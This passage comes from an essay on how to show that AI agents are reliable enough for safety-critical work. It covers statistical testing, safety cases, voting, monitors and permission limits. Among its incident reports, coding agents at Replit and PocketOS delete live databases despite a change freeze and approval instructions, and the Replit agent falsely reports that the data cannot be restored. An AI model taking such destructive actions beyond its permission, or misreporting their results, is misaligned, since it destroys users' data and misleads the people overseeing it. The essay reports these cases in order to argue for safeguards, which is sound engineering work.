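An agent that passes such a test may still not satisfy the law. In England, companies must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and Ladkin (2008) reports that the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a system meets this requirement. A company that could make its agent much safer at little cost would have to do so, even if the agent already outperformed people.

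The human benchmark is most convincing when a person now does the work with few other safeguards and the number of cases stays about the same. A hospital, for example, could compare the harm per patient with and without the agent, which would include the mistakes that staff catch and the new ones the agent introduces. The benchmark is a poor choice when an automatic system already does the job. The tank's shutdown may fail only once in 200 demands, while a hurried operator fails about once in 11, so replacing the shutdown with an agent as reliable as that operator would make bursts about 18 times as frequent.

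## How much testing would show that an agent is safe enough

Once a company knows how often its agent is allowed to fail, it has to show that the agent stays within that limit. The most direct way is to run the agent many times in realistic conditions and count the dangerous failures. For the strictest limits, a single system would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years. Such testing is practical for looser limits, but only if several assumptions hold that are doubtful for AI agents.

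### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing on each demand, and the demands are independent. Its chance of completing n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three, used earlier for repeated runs, comes from finding the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

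p ≈ 3 / n

An agent with a failure rate above this limit would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so a test with no failures gives 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is no higher than the limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

An agent must handle about 30,000 demands without failure to support a claim that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The same calculation works for limits on failures per hour. The table shows the results for the upper limit of each safety integrity level (SIL) and for the limit on catastrophic aircraft failures.

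| Limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a single system |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2: one in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3: one in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4: one in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Aircraft: one in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

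Running 100 copies of the agent at once could cut the SIL 1 test to about four months, but testing to the aircraft limit would still take 34 years with 10,000 copies.

### What one failure does to the requirement

If the agent fails once, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which the chance of at most one failure is 5%. That rate is about 4.7/n, so the test must be 58% longer than one with no failures to support the same claim.

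| Failures during the test | Demands needed to support one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The tester should choose the length of the test in advance. If a company plans 30,000 demands, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 47,400, it has given the agent two chances to pass. With two chances, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

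As in the earlier test for a 99% success rate, an agent has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. An agent with half the permitted failure rate would get through 30,000 demands without a failure only 22% of the time.

These figures assume that nobody changes the agent after the failure. Developers usually want to fix the cause, but the repaired agent is a different system, so the demands that the old version handled without failure no longer count in full as evidence that the new one is safe.

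### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see such a system fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but they noted that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

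They also considered two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to record how the failure rate falls as developers find and remove faults, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend had continued perfectly, finding the last fault that needed removing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two of them produce. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, two would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But the teams may misunderstand the same requirement. If this makes two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. A tester who cannot assume independence has to measure the joint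 failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single system to the same standard.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. The remaining options were to use the system with limited confidence in its safety, not use it, or openly accept a less strict requirement. They regarded the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

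Neither paper sets one numerical limit for all systems. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people had often credited them with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability a company can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the company can do.

The pessimistic figures don't apply to slow systems that a simulator can test much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month meets their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They left such systems out of their conclusion because their paper is about real-time systems, and slow systems usually aren't real-time. Flight controls, which are real-time systems, receive about ten or more inputs a second.

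Many agents are slow in this sense. The agent in the earlier example makes a critical decision once every ten hours, so SIL 1 permits one dangerous error in 10,000 critical decisions. If a simulator could present one critical decision a minute, the 30,000 tests would take three weeks instead of 34 years. A thousand copies running in parallel could complete the 30 million tests for SIL 4 in the same time.

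Littlewood and Strigini noted that fast, cheap computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the simulator and the judge then limit confidence in the result. Thirty million decisions without a failure are weak evidence of safety if the simulator leaves out the situations the agent handles badly.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The rule of three does not take into account anything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods start with what the assessor believes about the failure rate and revise that belief as results arrive, so an optimistic starting belief can produce an optimistic conclusion. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this danger because the assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation assumes the worst about whatever that belief leaves open.

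Suppose an assessor believes, with probability θ, that an agent's failure rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a limit b. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and only just above b otherwise. A rate just above b is the worst case because, of all the unacceptable rates, it is the most likely to produce a clean test. After n clean demands, the assessor can be confident that the agent meets the limit to the degree

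θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nb)]

The next table takes b as one failure in 10,000 demands and ε as one in 100,000.

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most one in 100,000 | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence in one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Strong earlier evidence, such as long use of a similar system or a formal proof of a simple component, can therefore cut the testing by almost three quarters. An assessor with serious doubts needs more tests than the rule of three gives. A 90% starting belief is hard to justify for a language model, since measured error rates on agent benchmarks are mostly between a few per cent and more than half.

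A related approach suits systems in which a simple component backs up a complex one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that good development practice is evidence that software has no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how an assessor can multiply the complex component's failure rate by the probability that the simple one has a relevant fault. If the complex component fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains such a fault, the two together fail at most about once in 100,000 demands. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend the method to systems that must respond within a set time.

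### Assumptions that agents strain

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of the agent's real work, and even a small gap can matter. If the tests leave out a kind of demand that makes up 1% of real work, and the agent fails one in 100 of those demands, they alone produce one failure in every 10,000 demands overall. The agent could pass 30,000 tests and still exceed the limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists benchmarks that better predict agents' reliability in real use among its research priorities.

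The trials must also be independent. A company could produce 30,000 tests by writing 300 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the agent handles all versions of a scenario the same way, the company has effectively run only 300 tests, which support a failure rate of about one in 100. The effective number of tests is usually somewhere between 300 and 30,000, because rewording changes some results.

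Failures in use may not be independent either. Carchidi describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that put out traffic lights, causing a number of Waymo's driverless cars to stop in the streets. Waymo's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed, and the company suspended its service for the day. The city could not have known from a low average failure rate to expect so many failures at once.

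Testing also depends on recognising failures. If a judge detects only half of them, n runs with no detected failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at 6/n rather than 3/n. If the judge always misses a certain kind of error, no number of tests will reveal it. This is a particular risk when one language model judges another, because both may make the same mistake. Human judges would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 runs at five minutes each.

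### Why a new version weakens earlier evidence

The calculations also assume that the system stays the same, but AI companies replace their models often. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Opus between November 2025 and April 2026. An agent that handles 100 demands a day would need 300 days to complete 30,000, and its developer might replace the model several times in that period.

When engineers change a conventional program, they can often identify the functions affected and retest only those. A language model isn't divided into such functions, and further training can alter many of its weights at once, so any of its answers may change. Adding one sentence to an agent's standing instructions doesn't change the weights, but the model processes that sentence on every demand, even unrelated ones.

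A new model is usually better on average, though GPT-6 Astra solved fewer of Microsoft's office tasks than the older GPT-5.4. Even when a new version solves more tasks overall, it may fail some that the old one handled correctly, and safety depends on whether any of these new failures are dangerous.

Test results from an earlier version still have some value. Suppose the earlier version has shown a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, and an assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse. Under the conservative Bayesian calculation, the new version must handle 17,300 demands without a failure to support a claim that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000, compared with 30,000 if the assessor ignores the earlier version. Running both versions on the same demands and examining every difference can help justify the 80% confidence.

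A company can also keep using the tested version for as long as the provider offers it. This keeps the test evidence about the model valid, but not the evidence about websites, databases and customers, which continue to change.

### Driverless cars

Attempts to show by experience that an AI system is safe are best documented for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. As benchmarks, they used the 2013 rates for American drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

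| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The bottom row also requires an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the cars really are 20% safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the top figure for deaths and about 500 years to cover the bottom one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

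RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Putting the cars on the road early might improve them faster and save more lives overall, but public anger after a crash could stop the whole industry.

Waymo has since driven far enough to answer part of the question. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its safety data. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of five urban areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes, and include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

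| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. The upper 95% limit for a count of three serious crashes is 7.8, which would still be 87% below the human figure. Because the improvement is so large, Waymo needed far fewer miles to demonstrate it than the 161 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% reduction in injuries.

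The human benchmark is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes, because people often don't report their crashes, while Waymo has to report its own to the federal road safety agency. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%.

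The average hides differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. If Waymo's cars had no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles required in the table, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately, so it includes them with serious injuries.

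The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison excludes freeways, and the cities get no appreciable snow. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also combines results from many software versions, because each version alone has driven too few miles for firm conclusions. This makes the total weaker evidence about the version now in use.

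Events on freeways in November 2026 showed why these limits matter. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter reports that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California once before in 2026.

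The freeway ban is consistent with the low injury rate on city streets, because a car that enters a closed lane appears in the crash statistics only if it hits something. Such incidents are still important evidence, because they happen more often than serious crashes and can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

We can learn little from Waymo's cars about how safe a language-model agent would be. Their driving system does one job, with sensors and vehicles chosen for it, in areas the company selects, and it can request information from remote staff when a situation is unclear. Its exposure can be measured in miles, and crashes are comparatively easy to recognise. A general-purpose agent has no such clear unit of exposure, and its failures are harder to recognise, so comparable evidence would be harder to collect.

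### Safety cases

Waymo could not wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before it removed the human drivers, so it bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To support its main claim, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, the company breaks down the possible hazards, sets criteria for each and tests every new version against those criteria. It later uses crash data to check whether the process worked.

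Some evidence for such a case can come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Waymo also compares its system with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard, a harder standard than the average driver. Simulation can test dangerous situations that are rare on the road, but its value depends on how realistic it is.

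A company could build a similar case for an agent that takes emergency calls and dispatches ambulances. Suppose it claims that the agent sends an ambulance to the wrong address at most once in 10,000 calls.

| What the company must show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The tests resemble real calls | A random sample of recent calls, including poor lines and callers who are unsure where they are |
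| The agent rarely gets the address wrong | 33,300 separate calls without a detected error |
| The judge recognises wrong addresses | A trial in which it found at least 90% of planted errors |
| The tested agent is the one in use | Records of the model version, instructions and tools |
| The calls have not changed | Regular comparison of new calls with the test sample |

The number of test calls is 30,000 divided by 0.9, to allow for errors the judge misses. The test result supports only one line of the argument, and the other lines are reasons to believe the result applies to real calls. The table shows which evidence the company has to collect again if it replaces the model.

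A safety case also shows when more testing would not help. If an assessor is only 90% confident that the test calls resemble real ones, and knows nothing about how the agent would perform if they don't, the tests cannot justify more than 90% confidence in the claim, however many calls the agent handles correctly. The company would do better to spend its money on a more representative sample.

The argument can still be wrong. The company that wants approval usually writes it, and may leave out a hazard or choose favourable evidence. An independent assessor therefore has to look for missing hazards as well as check the evidence provided. After release, the company should use incidents to test particular claims. The construction-zone incidents, for example, are evidence against any claim that Waymo's cars reliably recognise closed freeway lanes, even though the cars' record on city streets remains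 good.

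## Making a system safer than the agent inside it

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the product. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But the freeze did not remove the agent's ability to change live data.

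The agent then wrongly reported that Lemkin could not restore the database. He tried anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases, where agents try out changes, from live ones. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the company's system. It found an access token on the user's computer for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token to manage web domains. But the token gave access to everything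 in the account.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could cancel the deletion within 48 hours. Railway's programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately and made their backups unavailable. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The gap existed before this incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted the same way 11 days earlier.

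Public records such as OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describe incidents like these but do not count the runs that ended without harm, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They can also contain mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. Incident reports are more useful for finding missing protections, which Replit and Railway added without needing a better model.

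### Voting among several runs

One way to remove errors is to run an agent three times and use the answer that at least two runs give. Suppose each run is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two runs are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has probability p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. This assumes that wrong runs always give the same answer. If they give different answers, there may be no majority, and the scaffold can refer the case to a person.

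Errors can also have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy that misleads every run. If a tenth of the errors have a common cause, all three runs are wrong together in 0.1% of cases, and voting corrects none of these. Voting cuts the other, independent errors from 0.9% of answers to about 0.02%. The final error rate is about 0.12%, four times as high as it would be if all errors were independent.

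| Share of errors with a common cause | One run | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 25% | 1% | 0.27% | 0.25% |

Adding more runs barely helps once most of the remaining errors have common causes. Voting does not help the steady agent described earlier, which fails the same 40 tasks out of 100 on every run. It would raise the erratic agent's success rate only from 60% to about 65%. On tasks where a run is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes the result worse.

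### Errors that programs and models share

Using different programs instead of repeated runs of one does not guarantee that failures will be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran every version on the same million test cases. Most versions failed very rarely, but on 1,255 of the tests at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Separate programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

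Language models share errors as well, so buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. It also found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

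Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The average correlation between the models' written answers was about 0.25. With that correlation, two models that are each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong 0.26% of the time, instead of the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. The models in the study had much higher error rates, so the correlation might differ for more accurate ones.

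Gorbett and colleagues also tried to detect errors from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also matters, so a company may gain more from a more accurate second model than from a more different one. Adding many models does not help much either. The paper cites Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

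A company can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "40 is less than 50" and "40 is more than 50". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. However, the check misses a model that gets both wrong, because its answers are consistent with each other.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A single agent that made one error per 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

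The researchers made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each request contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is wrong with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the chance that the wrong one gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

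When the error rate p is small, the chance of accepting a wrong move with a required lead of k is about pᵏ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two would let through about one wrong move in a million, so the system would probably fail somewhere in the puzzle. A lead of three reduces this to one in a billion, giving about a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. In the experiment, the system made every move correctly.

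The calculation works only if errors are nearly independent. When the researchers ran a sample of 10,000 steps twice, no step was wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few steps had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were very long or had the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

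The puzzle suited voting in several ways. Every request included a strategy, so the model did not have to find one. Each step had a single right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count matching votes. The text stayed short, and nothing happened outside the system before a vote ended. A refund agent's next step is harder to vote on, because the agent could word a database query in many acceptable ways and the vote would have to finish before the agent paid anyone. A conventional program can also solve the puzzle easily, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment shows that voting can control random errors over a very long task, provided someone can first divide the task into steps that the model usually gets right.

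### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor blocks or replaces unsafe actions, whatever led to them, whereas voting is meant to make the agent's answers correct. In one common design, a complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, and the monitor switches control to a much simpler, verified controller when the system nears an unsafe state.

Suppose an agent adjusts the heating and valves of a chemical tank to save energy. The tank is safe up to 10 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar a second, and the simple controller needs five seconds to stop a rise. The monitor must therefore switch control from the agent to the simple controller at 9.5 bar or below. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller keeps the tank under 10 bar from any condition in which it might take over, but they don't have to predict what the agent will do.

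This can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the agent causes a dangerous rise once in 10,000 hours, and the company will tolerate a burst once in ten million hours. The monitor and simple controller may then fail once in 1,000 times they are needed. By the rule of three, the company can support that failure rate with 3,000 successful trials of the monitor and controller. It can support the agent's rate with 30,000 hours without a dangerous rise, which a hundred copies of the agent could run in 12.5 days. Testing the agent alone to the final limit would take 30 million hours.

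The trials must include the unusual conditions that the agent's mistakes create, because a monitor that works well in ordinary conditions may fail in them. And if the agent and the monitor read the same faulty pressure sensor, the agent may keep heating the tank while the monitor detects nothing wrong.

The system also needs a safe state to fall back on. A machine can often stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Stopping can cause trouble when many systems do it at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. A monitor that intervenes too early can make the agent useless. If the agent saves energy only by running the tank at 9.8 bar, handing over control at 9.5 bar removes the benefit.

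### Limits on permissions

A permission limit makes an action impossible, unless the limit has a fault, because the program that receives the agent's request refuses it. An instruction such as Lemkin's freeze only makes the action less likely. Railway already offered tokens that covered only one workspace or one project. With a token for only a test project, the PocketOS agent could have made the same mistake without touching live data. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

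An analysis by the security company Obsidian Security, cited in an IEEE Computer Society article, found that 90% of agents in business software had more permissions than they needed, often ten times as many. The article recommends restricting which tools an agent can use and when, running it in an isolated environment, and checking its actions for potential damage.

Limits can also apply to the details of an action. An airline's refund tool could accept only bookings on cancelled flights, pay no more than the original fare and block a second refund on the same booking. If the agent then misread the policy, it could not overpay anyone, but it could still refuse a valid claim or refund a passenger who had asked for a new flight.

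An agent that has only a predefined set of tools may still delete the wrong project if one of those tools can delete projects, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that such an agent cannot "go rogue". Permission limits are most effective when the agent's job requires no dangerous actions, but a database administrator's agent may need to delete data every day.

### Actions that people can undo

If an agent needs to take risky actions, a company can make them reversible. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has waited 48 hours before carrying out any deletion requested through its programming interface. If one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake and customers notice 99% of these mistakes in time, only one deletion in a million causes permanent loss. Customers would probably notice a missing live database within minutes, but they might not miss an old archive for months.

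The delay must apply to every way of triggering the same action. An earlier technical post by Abdelwahab includes code that deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay or lacks certain details. A safer design would delay every deletion unless someone with special authority asked for an immediate one.

A recovery method that works at one level of a system may not work at another. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. Staff replied that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume, which Railway protects separately. The database had processed this customer's deletion as a normal change to its contents.

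Recovery also takes time. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already gone 30 hours without a working system. Advance checks matter most for the few things that nobody can undo, such as an injection or an email that someone has read.

### Formal proof of an agent's work

A formal proof can cover every input to a program, while testing checks only some of them. Suppose an agent writes the code that calculates refunds. Engineers state a property the code must have in a mathematical language, such as that a refund never exceeds the fare. The agent writes the code and a proof that it has this property. A small conventional program called a proof checker then verifies each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The agent's unreliability therefore doesn't make the accepted code less trustworthy, although the agent may need many attempts or never succeed.

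The proof covers only the requirements the engineers wrote down. If they forgot to require that each booking receives at most one refund, code that refunds a booking twice could still pass. The proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program, such as that the fare was entered correctly. If it wasn't, the code can do the calculation correctly and still produce the wrong refund.

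The same method can apply to an agent's plans. A checker could verify that a proposed sequence of valve movements never opens two particular valves at once, then let the plant carry it out. This requires an accurate model of how the valves behave.

### Tasks with no list of safe actions

Monitors, permission limits and proofs all require someone to define in advance what is safe. Engineers can do this for a tank by setting a maximum pressure. In medical diagnosis, whether an action is safe depends on the illness the agent is trying to identify. Sending home a patient with chest pain is right if the cause is a strained muscle, but may be fatal if it is a heart attack. A monitor that could distinguish the two would itself need to be good at diagnosis, so it would be no easier to verify than the agent.

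There is no safe fallback either, since admitting every patient would expose some to unnecessary tests and take beds from others who need them. The agent can also cause harm by leaving something out, such as a blood test. A conventional program can still block an excessive dose or a drug the patient is allergic to. These checks are worth having, but they do not prevent a wrong diagnosis.

Agents that repair computer systems face a similar difficulty. Restarting a server may end one outage but make another much worse. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents with permission to make repairs to fix many problems alone. He worries about the rare outage in which an agent's failed repairs make matters worse before anyone calls an engineer. The engineer would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent changed. Limiting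 the agent's permissions offers little protection here, because it needs powerful actions such as restarts to do its job.

Voting among models does not require a list of safe actions, but it cannot remove errors that the models share. For tasks without such a list, a company depends heavily on human review and the agent's own accuracy.

### Whether the model needs to give guarantees

Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, has said of AI agents, "There is no way they can be reliable" (Landymore, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*). *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) gives the argument behind this claim. A model that reads N tokens does roughly N² × d calculations to produce the next one, where d is how many numbers represent each token. Sikka and Sikka argue that a model cannot correctly perform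 a task that requires more calculations than this, and that a second model cannot reliably check the result.

This limit is far above what most agents' work requires. By the paper's measurement, a small Llama model does about 109 billion calculations for a 17-token request. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the usual method takes a million multiplications. Deciding on a refund takes even less calculation, yet agents get refunds wrong, so the limit cannot explain most of the errors researchers have measured.

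A model can also do more calculations by producing more tokens. Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models can't produce nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. But an agent can write and run a conventional program, so the model doesn't have to do the calculations itself. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can overcome some of the limits. One of their examples of failure is the Towers of Hanoi, which Meyerson and colleagues' system solved four months later.

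Checking is also often easier than the paper suggests. Its example is proving that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, which by brute force would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. But a safety rule rarely requires the best answer. A program can check that a route visits every city and is shorter than 500 km by comparing two lists and adding up 20 distances.

Carchidi bases his doubts on measured performance. He quotes the National Academies' 2025 report, which calls the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% safety "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". He favours hybrid systems that combine machine learning with symbolic AI, which follows human-written rules and logic, and proposes $1.5 billion of US research funding over five years. In one of his examples, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking problems in 2024, but only 23.6%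 of a set of longer ones. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved every problem in both sets. Newer models may do much better, but a high score still does not prove that the next plan is correct.

The planner's guarantee covers only the formal problem it is given. In a hybrid system, a language model might write that problem from a person's request, and if the model misunderstood the request, the planner could produce a correct plan for the wrong problem. Carchidi also acknowledges that symbolic systems fail in situations not covered by the knowledge people have given them.

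The main reply to both arguments is that the guarantee has to cover the whole system, of which the model is only one part. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that trust in high-assurance engineering comes from the architecture, backed by tests and evidence. Brooker (2025) sees conventional code and logic solvers as tools that make agents more powerful. Safety standards also do not demand certainty. As the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests, errors that nobody can rule out may still be rare enough to accept.

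It would be hard to close the gap that the National Academies describe through architecture alone. Suppose an agent makes 20 critical decisions a year and gets 95% of them right, so a safeguard must step in about once a year. The IEC's limit for a single system is one failure in 100,000 demands. Even with a safeguard that reliable, one critical decision in two million would cause harm, which is 5,000 times as many as the National Academies' figure allows. The company would need a second safeguard that fails at most once in 5,000 times, and evidence that the two fail independently. Making the agent more accurate would reduce the demands on both safeguards.

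Carchidi objects to the proposal to isolate a model from the critical parts of a system. He argues that an unreliable component threatens the whole system if it is inside the critical parts, and is of little use if its outputs don't matter. This is too pessimistic about the tank, where an agent can save energy every day while the monitor and the simple controller prevent a burst. The objection is strong in diagnosis, where the agent is useful because of its judgement and an error in that judgement can kill the patient.

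## What is permitted in medicine, industrial control, aviation and weapons

In January 2026, Utah began a programme in which an AI agent renews prescriptions, although a simple monitor cannot tell whether a drug suits a patient. Security agencies advise industrial plants not to use language models for safety decisions, and Europe's proposed aviation rules do not yet cover these models. The US government and Anthropic disagree about who should set the limit on AI use in weapons.

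### Medical advice and the wording of the question

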